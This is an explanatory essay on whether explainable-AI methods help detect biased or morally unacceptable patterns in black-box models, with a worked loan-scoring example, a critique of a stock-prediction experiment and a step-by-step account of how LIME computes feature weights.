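# Explainable AI and the detection of biased or morally unacceptable patterns in black-box models

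## Opaque models and the patterns people want to find in them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research into ways of showing people why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Banks, hospitals, employers and courts use such models to help decide who gets a loan, a treatment, a job interview or bail. Many of the models are opaque, or "black boxes", which means that people who want the reasons for an output cannot get them. Much of the demand for explanations comes from a worry about bias, since a model may be turning people down for indefensible reasons that nobody can see.

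### From written rules to learned ones

A bank that wants to automate its lending could write a rule to lend to anyone who earns at least £25,000 a year and has missed no more than one payment in the past two years. A programmer then turns the rule into code. Because the bank wrote down its criteria before the program existed, rejected applicants can read the rule to find out why they were refused. Programmers can still make mistakes when translating a policy into code, or fill its gaps with their own judgement, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning.

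A trained classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes such as "will repay" and "will default", is made differently. Suppose the bank has records of 50,000 past loans. Each record gives the borrower's income, missed payments and postcode, and whether they repaid. A learning algorithm starts with a formula containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and gradually adjusts them until the formula's predictions fit the recorded outcomes well. The bank's developers choose the type of formula, the algorithm and the records. They do not usually choose the parameter values, and in that sense they do not fully determine how the model solves its problem, as Zednik argued in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019).

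The bank can measure the model's accuracy without understanding how it works. It holds back 10,000 of the records during training, runs the finished model on them, and counts how often the prediction matches what the borrower did. This test needs only the inputs, outputs and known outcomes. It shows very little about why the model makes its predictions, because quite different formulas can do about equally well on the same records. Molnar (2025), in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a handbook on interpretable machine learning, calls this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 Japanese film in which four incompatible versions of a murder story explain the events equally well. One loan model might depend mostly on missed payments and another mostly on postcode, even though both are equally accurate.

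### What makes a model opaque, and to whom

The philosopher Paul Humphreys, whose definition Zednik adopts, calls a system opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know, at that time, every element that matters for explaining what it does. On this definition, a model is opaque only relative to a particular person, such as an applicant, a loan officer or a regulator, and the cause can differ between them. Selbst and Barocas (2018) distinguish three causes in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, building on a classification by Jenna Burrell.

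Secrecy makes a model opaque to people without access to it, such as loan applicants, but not to the bank's own developers, who can open every file. Applicants may not know that a model scored them, or may know but have no idea what went into the score. Companies keep models secret to protect an investment, or because they fear that applicants would game the inputs. This kind of opacity is not specific to machine learning, since a lender can also keep a paper rulebook secret.

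Lack of expertise is a separate obstacle that publishing the code does not remove. If the bank put its source code online, most applicants, loan officers and judges could not understand it, though a statistician working for a consumer group might.

Complexity is the cause that can defeat the developers too. Selbst and Barocas call it inscrutability: the rules in the model are so many and so entangled that inspecting them does not lead to understanding. As a minimum test of understanding they use simulation, that is, whether a person can work out what the model will do with a given input. A simple loan model passes. Say it computes a score

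z = −1 − 0.05 × (income in thousands of pounds) + 0.8 × (missed payments) + 0.6 × (1 for a postcode in an area with many past defaults, otherwise 0)

and converts it into a probability of default, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The bank refuses anyone whose p is above 20%. An applicant who earns £30,000, has missed one payment and lives in a marked area has z = −1 − 1.5 + 0.8 + 0.6 = −1.1, which gives p ≈ 25%, and the bank refuses. With an address outside the marked areas the same person has z = −1.7 and p ≈ 15%, and gets the loan.

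Selbst and Barocas list four mathematical properties that affect how hard a model is to follow, and the score z is simple on all four. It is linear, so each extra £1,000 of income lowers it by the same 0.05. It is monotonic, so another missed payment always raises it. It is continuous in income, with no sudden jumps. Its dimensionality, the number of variables it takes in, is only three. If the bank replaced the formula with the sum of 800 decision trees, each branching on the three inputs in its own way, the score might jump at £27,400 in some postcodes but not in others, and a second missed payment might count heavily below a certain income and hardly at all above it. Every branch would be readable, but nobody could hold them all in mind. A patient analyst could still chart much of this with three inputs, but not with three hundred, because people cannot picture more than three dimensions.

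Neural networks, the models behind most current AI, often form internal representations that do not correspond to individual parameters, as Zednik notes. Even someone who knew the value of every parameter might therefore miss these representations. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) still describes the functions that such networks learn as relatively incomprehensible, and the learning process as opaque too.

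*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that decision-makers control how complex a model is when they pick an algorithm, and that they may gain from complexity because an opaque model helps them avoid accountability. This criticism is reasonable in the loan example, where the bank could have kept the short formula. People disagree about how often a short formula would be good enough in practice.

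What a person needs to know about a model also depends on that person's task. In Zednik's version of the loan case, the model takes income, date of birth and home address as inputs. A back-office employee needs to know that an output of 0.794 means high risk, while a refused applicant needs to know which factors led to the refusal. An examiner, such as a regulator or a lawyer, needs to find out whether the model associates a foreign place of birth with high risk, and an engineer who has to correct that needs to know which variables inside the model to change. An explanation in plain English might be enough for the applicant but useless to the engineer.

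### Explanations, transparency and readable models

Explainability has no agreed definition. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper on how financial regulators can address AI explainability, compares several official definitions. US agencies define it as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". The OECD asks that the people affected by an outcome be able to understand how the system arrived at it. A technical manual could therefore satisfy the US definition, but it would not satisfy the OECD's unless a refused applicant could follow it.

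For finding bias, a more useful distinction is between describing a system and explaining a decision. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) uses "transparency" for a general account of how a system operates and "explanation" for the reasons behind a particular outcome. An explanation should let an observer tell how far a given input influenced the output, by answering at least one of three questions. What were the main factors? Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one? The loan formula can be used to answer all three for the applicant with a 25% risk score. A missed payment and a marked postcode raised the score. Either a clean payment record or an income of about £36,000 would have brought it under 20%. A colleague with the same pay and the same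 missed payment got the loan because their address was not in a marked postcode.

Explanations can also be local, covering one case and those similar to it, or global, covering the model's behaviour as a whole. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines an explanation of an opaque model f as a second model, T, that has low complexity and approximates f well over some region of the possible inputs. T is a global explanation if the region contains all the inputs relevant to the task. It is a local explanation of f at a particular case x\* if the region is only the ball B_r(x\*), the set of all inputs x whose distance d(x, x\*) from x\* is at most r. A local explanation can be accurate within its region and wrong elsewhere. In the 800-tree model, a missed payment might matter a lot for people who resemble the applicant on £30,000 and not at all for people on £90,000.

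The short loan formula is an interpretable model, simple enough for a person to follow its reasoning without a separate explanation. The bank's 800 trees need a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces once the model is finished. For example, an analyst might shuffle the postcodes at random among the applicants and measure how much the model's error grows. A large rise means the predictions depended on postcode. Feature attribution methods instead score each input's influence on a single prediction. LIME, from 2016, is an early and well-known example. Molnar remarks that attribution methods are themselves a kind of model built on top of the original, so their results are estimates.

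The border between interpretable and opaque models is not sharp. Even the loan formula's coefficients take some arithmetic to interpret in percentages, and a formula of the same type with hundreds of inputs can be read one coefficient at a time but hardly as a whole. Molnar would call only the very simplest models "entirely interpretable", if any.

### Four kinds of unwanted pattern

The simplest pattern an examiner might look for is direct use of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex that must not count in certain decisions for legal or moral reasons. If the bank adds a field for sex to its records and the trained model gives that field any weight, two applicants who differ only in sex will get different scores. An examiner can tell from the list of inputs that this could happen, but needs some view of how the model uses those inputs to show that it does.

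Deleting a protected field seldom helps much, because other inputs can act as proxies for it, as Cofone explains in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*. A proxy is an input that is not itself protected but carries information about something that is. The loan model has no field for ethnicity, but if most people in the marked postcodes belong to one ethnic minority, the extra 0.6 still falls mainly on them. Income is also correlated with ethnicity and sex in many places, yet few people would forbid a lender to ask about it. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, says there is no obvious way to determine how strong such a correlation must be before it is worrisome, or how relevant an input must be to justify its use despite the correlation.

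A spurious pattern is a regularity that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with the task. Imagine that clerks at one branch filled in the missed-payments field only after a loan had gone bad. In that branch's records, an empty field almost always goes with repayment, and the model learns this pattern. For a new applicant, an empty field means nothing. The accuracy test will not reveal the problem, because the 10,000 held-back records come from the same clerks. Zednik retells a similar well-known story, probably apocryphal, about a neural network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. The friendly tanks had all been photographed on a sunny day and the enemy tanks on a cloudy one, so the network was sorting the photographs by weather.

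The fault can also lie in the target label, which is what the bank trains the model to predict. Suppose the bank uses its loan officers' past approvals instead of repayments, and the officers were harsher on applicants from certain districts. A model that accurately predicts their decisions will be harsher on those applicants too. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan discuss a case that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019, in which a health-care algorithm predicted medical costs in order to pick patients who would benefit from extra care. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick patients of other races, partly because of disparities in the care they received, so the algorithm underestimated how much they would benefit. This kind of bias is hard to find by inspecting a model. An explanation might list past costs and diagnoses, which are sensible predictors of future cost, but the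 problem would still be the decision to predict cost. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan also raise the possibility that the health system's real aim was to save money, in which case the target matched the goal and the criticism should fall on the goal itself.

### Faulty patterns and wrongful ones

A pattern can be biased or faulty without being both. The postcode term in the loan formula, for example, may be accurate. Perhaps people in the marked areas do default more often, because earlier lenders stayed away and left them with little savings and expensive debts. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) warn that data mining can turn up useful regularities that are "really just preexisting patterns of exclusion and inequality". Dropping the term would make the model's predictions worse, but it might still be the right thing to do, and measuring accuracy cannot settle whether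 it is.

The reverse case is probably common. Suppose an accident in the data leads the model to add 0.001 to the score of anyone whose income is an odd number of pounds. This is an error, but it changes almost no decisions and burdens no group in particular, so hardly anyone has a reason to care.

Some patterns fit neither label. If the bank finds that people who apply on Tuesdays repay more reliably, an explanation can show this pattern clearly and still leave everyone unsure how to judge it. Selbst and Barocas call such patterns nonintuitive rather than inscrutable, because the rule is easy to read but nobody can give a sensible account of why it holds.

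Two arguments for making models explainable start from this. The detection case is that explanations help the people responsible for a model find biased or faulty patterns, which they cannot find, or find too late, while the model stays opaque. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give regulators a cautious version of this argument, writing that complexity can raise the risk of biases going undetected. The autonomy case, which Vaassen set out in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022), is that people need to know what drives important decisions about them in order to shape their own lives, even when the model is reliable and fair. The examiner wants to see the 0.6 on the postcode because it may be discrimination, while the applicant on £30,000 may care more about learning that a clean payment record would have been enough.

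## The argument that opacity keeps bias from being found

The detection case rests on four premises:

1. A trained model can follow patterns that are biased, faulty or morally unacceptable.
2. The model's accuracy on test data does not show whether it follows such patterns.
3. An explanation shows which factors drove an output.
4. A person who sees those factors can recognise an unacceptable one and act on it, for example by correcting the model or challenging the decision.

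The four premises support the weak conclusion that explanations help people find unacceptable patterns, but not the strong conclusion that people cannot find them without explanations. The premises rule out accuracy as a way of finding bias, but a bank could use other measures. For instance, it could compare refusal rates between ethnic groups without any explanation. To establish the strong conclusion, one would have to show that every such alternative fails.

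Both conclusions have defenders. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) sorts the claims that 175 articles make about explainability and fairness. One author it quotes calls an understanding of how AI systems work "a precondition for ensuring their safety and fairness". Another lists explainability among "possible mechanisms" for making algorithms fairer. Deck and colleagues reject the precondition claim because comparing the rates at which a model classifies different groups can show that it meets a formal fairness standard, without any explanation method. They also found articles that treat explanation as enough to guarantee fairness. The argument about detection does not depend on this last claim, which is hard to defend because a bank could publish the 0.6 on the postcode and go on using it.

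### What a high accuracy score can hide

Good evidence supports the premise about accuracy. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined about 45,000 news articles that researchers often use to train fake-news detectors. The genuine articles all came from the news agency Reuters, and the fake ones came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A simple classifier based on word counts reached an F1 score of 0.9935 on held-out articles. (F1 combines the share of flagged articles that really are fake with the share of fake articles that the classifier flags, and 1 is perfect.) But the name Reuters appeared in 99.2% of the genuine articles and almost none of the fake ones. Thousands of articles were duplicates, and the two groups shared no topic labels, so a classifier given only the topic label scored 1.

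Removing all three giveaways lowered the score only to 0.9814, because the publishers' house styles still differed. Verma then ran the trained classifiers on LIAR, a separate collection of short political claims that fact-checkers had rated. The classifiers ranked true and false claims hardly better than chance, and none beat always guessing the more common class. One of them, a small neural language model, had scored 0.9995 on validation articles from the original collection.

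Like the clerks' empty fields in the loan records, such a shortcut goes undetected in an ordinary test, so *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) recommends also testing on at least one other collection. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) notes that people who examine a deployed model often have only the finished model and a held-out set without group labels, and they may not know which attribute to worry about.

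Verma's audit casts doubt on the strong conclusion, however. Its most informative results came from changing the data, by withholding the text or switching to another collection, which anyone could do with a completely opaque model. The word-count classifier was readable, with one weight for each word or word pair, but a short list of the top factors would have missed most of the pattern. The pattern was spread thinly over the whole vocabulary, and deleting the 1,000 most heavily weighted words still left an F1 of 0.926.

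Accuracy is no better as a guide to social bias. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) found that a model picked at random from a set of about equally accurate models for the same task is much less fair than the fairest one in the set. A developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer the fairer model. But their fairness measures, such as whether two groups get favourable predictions at the same rate, again need only the model's outputs.

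*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a harder case from earlier work, in which two credit-scoring models made identical predictions on every record. Gender influenced one model's decisions, while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. Comparing approval rates on those records could not distinguish the models. The strong conclusion is most plausible here, because the decisions are the same and the wrong lies in how one model reached them. Even so, an examiner might distinguish the models by changing the recorded gender of some applicants and running both again.

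### Explanation on the model of the courts

Doshi-Velez and colleagues would count that last check as an explanation. Their working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists started from the explanations that people and US courts already demand of human decision-makers. They want an explanation to answer three questions, each of which helps with a different problem. Asking for the main factors lets someone confirm that a prosecution took no account of race, or that a custody ruling did consider the child's interests. Asking whether changing one factor would have changed the decision is most useful when a piece of information has both proper and improper uses; their example is race in college admissions. Asking why similar cases came out differently tests consistency, since a bank may properly rely on income but should not weigh it heavily for one applicant and lightly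 for another in much the same position.

Explanations take time and effort, so the group does not think that every decision calls for one. A doctor who explained each diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. They find that society expects an explanation when three conditions hold:

1. The decision affects someone other than the person who made it.
2. There is some use in knowing that it was wrong, such as compensating the victim or deciding better next time.
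3. There is some reason to suspect an error.

These conditions are matters of degree. When a harm is serious and can still be corrected, fairly weak evidence of error may justify a demand for explanation.

Suspicion can arise from the inputs to a decision, as when a surgeon refuses to operate because of the phase of the moon, or when a lender has access to a forbidden attribute or a proxy for one. It can also arise from the results. If two apparently identical applicants get different answers, an irrelevant factor may have made the difference. Even when the inputs and results both look proper, there can be grounds for suspicion if the decision-maker has the power and the incentive to profit at other people's expense. The group gives company directors as an example.

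The need for prior suspicion matters a good deal to this argument. According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, the plaintiff in most US discrimination cases must produce some evidence of intentional bias before the defendant has to offer a competing explanation. In jury selection, employment and housing, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes a race or gender can be enough to shift this burden. Dai and colleagues describe a similar sequence in disparate-impact cases, which concern practices that distribute opportunities unequally between groups. The plaintiff shows the unequal rates, and the company replies that its business needs the practice. The plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory system that would meet the same need.

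So in these procedures, someone notices unequal outcomes first and then uses an explanation to settle whether there is an innocent reason for them. Explanations are useful here, which fits the weak conclusion, but this doesn't support the idea that bias stays hidden until someone explains the model.

### Probing a model without opening it

Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that AI systems can usually provide the kind of explanation courts ask for without anyone tracing the computation inside the model. To test whether gender influenced a loan decision, an examiner can run the application as submitted, then reverse the gender and run it again. A different result is reasonable evidence that gender played a role. The company may then want to know whether bad data or a bad algorithm was responsible, but the law does not require that level of explanation.

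The group proposes that a separate system produce the explanations, which need only be local but should remain accurate when the facts change. If a bank attributes a refusal to low income, and the income figure turns out to be a bookkeeping error, the corrected application should normally succeed.

A sceptic about explainability could call the gender check an outcome test, since it only compares outputs for altered inputs. Part of the dispute over the strong conclusion is therefore about what counts as an explanation. If every informative probe of a model counts, it is nearly trivial that nobody can find bias without explanations. The claim becomes interesting, and much harder to defend, if an explanation must go beyond comparing outputs and give an account of the factors behind a decision.

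Reversing one field does not catch proxies, such as the postcode in the loan formula. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that to find out whether a system has built a proxy for a protected attribute, its designers must collect that attribute, and the law must allow them to. Without the applicants' ages, for example, nobody can identify which other inputs stand in for age. The group wants rules that restrict such data to checking the system, so that a loan officer cannot look up the forbidden information and combine it with the model's advice.

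Some inputs are difficult to alter. To test for gender bias in a security system that works from photographs, the examiner would need a second face that matched the first in every respect except gender.

Proxies also undermine explanations based on importance scores. Deck and colleagues point out that a low score for a protected attribute does not show that a model treats groups equally, because popular methods such as LIME do not account for correlations between that attribute and other inputs. A company could exploit this to make a discriminatory model look fair. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues more generally that post hoc methods without access to a model's inner workings cannot reliably certify that the model is fair. An explanation that reveals bias is much stronger evidence than one that reveals none. The weak conclusion still holds, since it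 requires only that explanations sometimes reveal bias.

### Costs of explanation and the alternatives to it

Building a system that can explain itself takes considerable engineering work, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues accept that a general requirement to do so might put smaller companies at a disadvantage. It might also reduce accuracy, if a system had to reject a good solution because nobody could reduce it to understandable factors. The people using the system could also pass over the best option for a worse one that is easier to defend in court. The group is less worried about trade secrets, because an examiner can probe a model without publishing its contents.

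They also list two alternatives to explanation. The rarer is a theoretical guarantee, such as the mathematical proofs that lead people to trust encryption. Guarantees are the best option where they exist, but they require a problem and a solution that can be stated completely in formal terms, which most real decisions do not allow. The main alternative is statistical evidence. A lender's records might show that it approves more loans for men than for women when other factors are equal. Statistics work well when people can define a bad outcome precisely in advance and can wait for some to happen. Statistics cannot establish who was at fault in a particular case. The group sees explanation as the best tool where the objectives are unclear and the inputs may contain errors.

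They write that some subtle kinds of discrimination may show up only in aggregate, which counts directly against the strong conclusion. A lender that is very slightly harsher on women might give a plausible reason for each refusal, and no single explanation would reveal the difference.

Their modest recommendation is that, for now, the law should require an explanation from an AI system wherever it would require one from a human, so that nobody can escape accountability by using a machine. Their argument is legal and conceptual. Because they ran no experiment, their work shows what an explanation could reveal in principle, but not how often one would help real examiners find a bias.

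### Turning a prediction into a story about evidence

The premise that people will recognise a fault when they see the factors is a claim about human behaviour. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes the hope behind this premise, which is that an explanation will help a person who has the final say notice when the AI is about to decide for discriminatory reasons. Biran and McKeown ran an early experiment on a related question in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* (2017). They wanted to help users who know nothing about machine learning decide whether to believe a prediction.

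Their method applies to linear models such as the loan formula. (For a more complex model they suggest first finding a linear approximation near the case at hand, as LIME does.) For a possible class y, such as "the price will rise", the model computes

f(y, x) = Σᵢ θ_yi · x_i

where x_i is the value of feature i (one of the inputs) in the case x, and θ_yi is the coefficient that the model has learned for that feature and class. The model predicts the class with the highest total. Biran and McKeown then calculate two numbers for each feature:

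Effect_yi = θ_yi · x_i

Importance_yi = θ_yi · (average of x_i over the training cases in class y)

A feature's effect is its contribution to this prediction, while its importance is its typical contribution to predictions of the same class. To separate high values from low ones, the method ranks features by importance and finds the smallest set that accounts for more than 75% of the total, treating positive and negative importance separately. The cut-off is halfway between the importance of the weakest feature in that set and that of the strongest one outside it, and the same cut-off applies to effects. Each feature then gets a "narrative role" based on how its effect compares with its importance.

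| | High positive effect | Low effect | High negative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High positive importance | Normal evidence | Missing evidence | Contrarian counter-evidence |
| Low importance | Exceptional evidence | Negligible | Exceptional counter-evidence |
| High negative importance | Contrarian evidence | Missing counter-evidence | Normal counter-evidence |

The novelty was showing users "missing evidence", meaning features that usually support such a prediction but did not this time, which may be a reason to doubt it. The software discards negligible features, uses templates to write a sentence about each of the others, and adds Wikipedia definitions where available.

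The method picks features by the size of their contribution, which is not always what someone looking for bias needs. In the loan formula, if past defaulters had missed 2.5 payments on average and half of them lived in marked postcodes, missed payments would have an importance of 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0 as evidence for default, and the postcode would have 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Missed payments carry 87% of the total, so only they rank as high, and the cut-off is 1.15. For the applicant on £30,000 with one missed payment, the postcode has an effect of 0.6. This is below the cut-off, so the method would drop the postcode as negligible, even though this applicant would have got the loan with a different address.

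Biran and McKeown acknowledge a related weakness. The justification can miss important evidence when the model splits it among several highly correlated features, giving each only a small weight. Proxies for a protected attribute are often groups of correlated features like these.

### The stock-price experiment

To test the justifications, Biran and McKeown trained a model on two years of daily prices for the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. The model used 23 features, such as recent returns and the price-to-earnings ratio, to predict whether a share's price would be higher or lower ten business days later. They report a test accuracy of 58.5%.

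They then recruited 33 people online, none with special experience of investing or machine learning, who answered 1,948 questions about 487 companies. For each question, participants saw the model's prediction for an unnamed share and said whether they would buy or avoid it. Some questions gave only the prediction, while others added a chart of the main features' effects, a written justification, or both. The two participants who made the most virtual money won a bonus.

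| | Prediction only | Chart | Text | Text and chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 23.85% | 28.67% | 29.1% | 32.17% |
| Bought shares that rose | 56.57% | 63.16% | 64.57% | 68.09% |
| Rising shares that participants bought | 15.51% | 23.27% | 22.71% | 26.59% |
| Agreement with the model | 85.22% | 81.93% | 83.98% | 81.31% |
| Average return | 1.71% | 2.1% | 2.79% | 2.42% |
| Said the information helped | 45.79% | 78.44% | 75.36% | 84.39% |

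All three kinds of justification raised the share of correct choices by a statistically significant amount. Participants also agreed with the model less often. Biran and McKeown take this as a sign that the justifications worked as intended, giving people enough information to decide that some predictions were wrong.

The accuracy in these results is oddly low. Even the best-informed participants managed only 32%, while tossing a coin would have given about 50%. The proportion of companies whose share price rose, π, can be calculated from the other rows of the table. Without a justification, participants wrongly avoided 84.49% of the rising shares, which is 0.845π of all cases. They also bought some shares that fell, and their 56.57% success rate on purchases implies that these were another 0.119π. These two kinds of error make up all the wrong choices, which were 76.15% of the total, so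 π is about 0.79. The figures for the other three conditions give the same answer.

Participants bought too few shares. Since 79% of the shares rose, buying all of them would have been right 79% of the time, but participants bought only about 22% when they saw just a prediction and about 31% when they also had text and a chart. When most shares rise, an extra purchase usually improves the score, even if the buyer has understood nothing. If participants had chosen their extra purchases at random from the shares they would otherwise have avoided, accuracy would have risen from 24% to about 30%. Most of the improvement to 32% might therefore come from buying more shares. The shares they chose still did worse than average, as only 68% of them rose.

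The model also seems to have done badly. Whenever a participant agreed with it, both were right or both were wrong. At 85.22% agreement, the model can have been right at most 23.85% + 14.78% = 38.63% of the time, far below its reported test accuracy. People who disagree with a model that is usually wrong will tend to make better choices, even if their reasons are poor. If the model had usually been right, the same drop in agreement could have made their choices worse.

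The published figures also conflict. Biran and McKeown write that the model predicted rises and falls about equally often. If so, participants who bought only 22% of the shares can have agreed with it at most 72% of the time, not the reported 85%. Either the agreement figure or the description of the predictions must be wrong, and the 38.63% ceiling depends on the agreement figure. All 487 predictions also cover the same two weeks, so a single swing in the market affected all of them.

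The experiment is modest evidence that justifications change people's choices, and weaker evidence that they help people spot a model's mistakes. It provides no evidence about social bias, because it included no protected groups and nobody asked the participants to look for an unacceptable reason. Vaassen cites both 2017 papers, among other sources, for the claim that grasping explanations improves our ability to assess whether algorithms are reliable and fair. However, Biran and McKeown tested something close to reliability, while Doshi-Velez and colleagues discuss fairness without testing anything.

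### Later experiments on spotting a model's mistakes

More recent studies give the idea mixed support. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to judge whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. All saw a language model's prediction, and three-quarters also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made no significant difference to participants' accuracy. People who saw a neutral explanation followed the model more often than people who saw the prediction alone. In an exploratory analysis, this extra reliance came largely from cases where the model was wrong.

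The content of an explanation may matter more than its presence. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates hard science and mathematics problems with an AI's answer, which was wrong half the time. Participants who saw only the answer caught about 47% of the wrong ones, going by the reported precision and recall. Those who also saw an argument for the answer caught about 42%, and those who saw arguments both for and against it caught about 53%. Each condition had only 25 participants, so these differences could partly be noise. The pattern is plausible, though, because someone who sees only arguments for an answer has few grounds for doubting it.

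*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a reason why results differ so much between tasks. It reanalyses two earlier studies and finds that explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive texts but hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, the explanations added little to what people already knew from reading the text. If this is right, explanations are most likely to help find bias where an examiner cannot otherwise see how a model uses an input such as a postcode, though neither of the reanalysed tasks involved looking for bias.

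## How LIME shows what a classifier relies on

Biran and McKeown's justifications start from a linear model, in which every input already has a coefficient. Neither the bank's 800 trees nor a neural network has a single coefficient for each input. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) produces a comparable list for almost any classifier. It alters a single case many times, records how the model's output changes, and estimates how much each part of the case contributed. It is "model-agnostic" because it needs only the model's outputs and assumes nothing about how the model works inside.

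Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* because they thought test accuracy alone was a poor reason to trust a model. One of their examples is a medical data set in which patients' ID numbers happened to correlate with what the model was meant to predict. This would be very hard to notice from the records and predictions, but a list of the factors behind one prediction would include the ID number.

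LIME's explanations are local because a simple model may approximate a complex one near a single case even when it cannot do so everywhere, as the companion paper *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) points out.

### From one case to a list of weights

LIME first breaks the case into parts that a person can understand. A text classifier may work on long rows of numbers that a reader can't interpret, computed from the words, so LIME describes a text by the words it contains. It divides an image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels. If the case x has d′ parts, its "interpretable representation" x′ is a row of d′ ones, each marking a part as present.

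LIME then makes altered copies of the case by switching off parts at random. Each copy is a row z′ of ones and zeros, which LIME translates back into a form z that the model accepts. It switches off a word by deleting it and an image patch by greying it out. LIME can't delete the income field from a loan application, so it has to fill in another value, such as a typical income.

Next, LIME runs the model on every copy and records f(z), the probability the model gives the class in question. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain one prediction of a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), which took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one image prediction by Inception, a Google neural network, took about ten minutes.

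Copies that differ little from the original say more about the model's behaviour near it, so each copy gets a weight for closeness:

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a distance between the original and the copy, and the width σ sets how fast the weight falls as the distance grows. Finally, LIME fits a linear model g(z′) = w · z′, with one coefficient in w for each part, by making this weighted squared loss small:

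L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over all the copies. Each term is the squared gap between the model's output and the linear imitation, multiplied by the closeness weight. The full objective adds a penalty for complexity:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

Here ξ(x) is the explanation of case x, G is the family of permitted explanations, and Ω(g) measures how complicated g is. Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to zero if g has at most K non-zero coefficients and to infinity otherwise, so K caps the length of the list. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so the software selects K parts with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

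### A refused applicant, worked through

Suppose the bank now uses the 800 trees. The applicant earns £30,000, has missed one payment and lives in a marked postcode. The trees give a 36% probability of default, and the limit is still 20%, so the bank refuses. An examiner switches a part off by replacing it with a reference value: an income of £40,000, no missed payments, or an unmarked postcode.

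Three parts have only 2³ = 8 on/off combinations, so the examiner can try them all. Let D² be the number of parts switched off and σ be 1.2, which makes the closeness weight halve, near enough, with each part removed. Suppose the trees give these outputs:

| Income of £30,000 | One missed payment | Marked postcode | Model's output f | Closeness weight π | Linear fit g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | 36% | 1 | 35% |
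| on | on | off | 12% | 1/2 | 14% |
| on | off | on | 27% | 1/2 | 28% |
| off | on | on | 30% | 1/2 | 30% |
| on | off | off | 9% | 1/4 | 7% |
| off | on | off | 9% | 1/4 | 9% |
| off | off | on | 21% | 1/4 | 23% |
| off | off | off | 6% | 1/8 | 2% |

With a constant term, which LIME software normally includes, the best-fitting linear model in percentage points is

g = 2 + 5 × (income) + 7 × (missed payment) + 21 × (postcode)

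The 21 is a weighted average of four differences. Switching the postcode on raises the output by 24 points when income and the missed payment are both on, by 18 when only income is on, by 21 when only the missed payment is on, and by 15 when both are off. The weights are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 2 : 1, so the average is (4 × 24 + 2 × 18 + 2 × 21 + 15) / 9 = 21. The same calculation gives 7 for the missed payment and 5 for income.

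The postcode therefore counts three times as much as the missed payment, and with K = 1 the explanation would include only the postcode. The table shows that a clean payment record and an income of £40,000 would together have lowered the risk only to 21%, and the bank would still have refused, while an unmarked postcode alone would have been enough for approval. An examiner could see this from the eight outputs without fitting anything because there are only three inputs. Three hundred inputs have more combinations than any computer could run, so a short list of weights becomes much more useful.

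The linear model also fits well. It accounts for 98% of the weighted variation in the outputs, and its largest error, 4 points, is on the copy least like the applicant.

### What the postcode's weight leaves open

The examiner now knows that the model relies on the postcode, but not whether that amounts to discrimination. A bank might use this same model in two cities. In one, 80% of the people in the marked areas belong to an ethnic minority. In the other, the marked areas have the same ethnic mix as the rest of the city, and residents default more often because a large factory closed. The weight is 21 in both cities because the calculation doesn't include ethnicity. To distinguish the two cases, the examiner needs data on the ethnic makeup of each area, the sort of data that Doshi-Velez and colleagues want designers to collect for checking.

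Overlapping inputs can make a pattern look weaker in LIME's list, as they can in Biran and McKeown's justifications. Suppose the trees also use the branch where a person applied, and add 21 points if either the postcode or the branch is in a marked area. Switching off one changes nothing while the other is on. With the same closeness weights as before, LIME gives each of them 7 points, no more than a single missed payment, although together they add 21. The altered copies would also include many people who live in one part of the city and bank in another, a combination that might be very rare among real applicants. *Regional Explanations* (2026) criticises LIME's usual sampling for ignoring such dependencies between inputs, which can make its explanations inconsistent.

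### Choosing which cases to read

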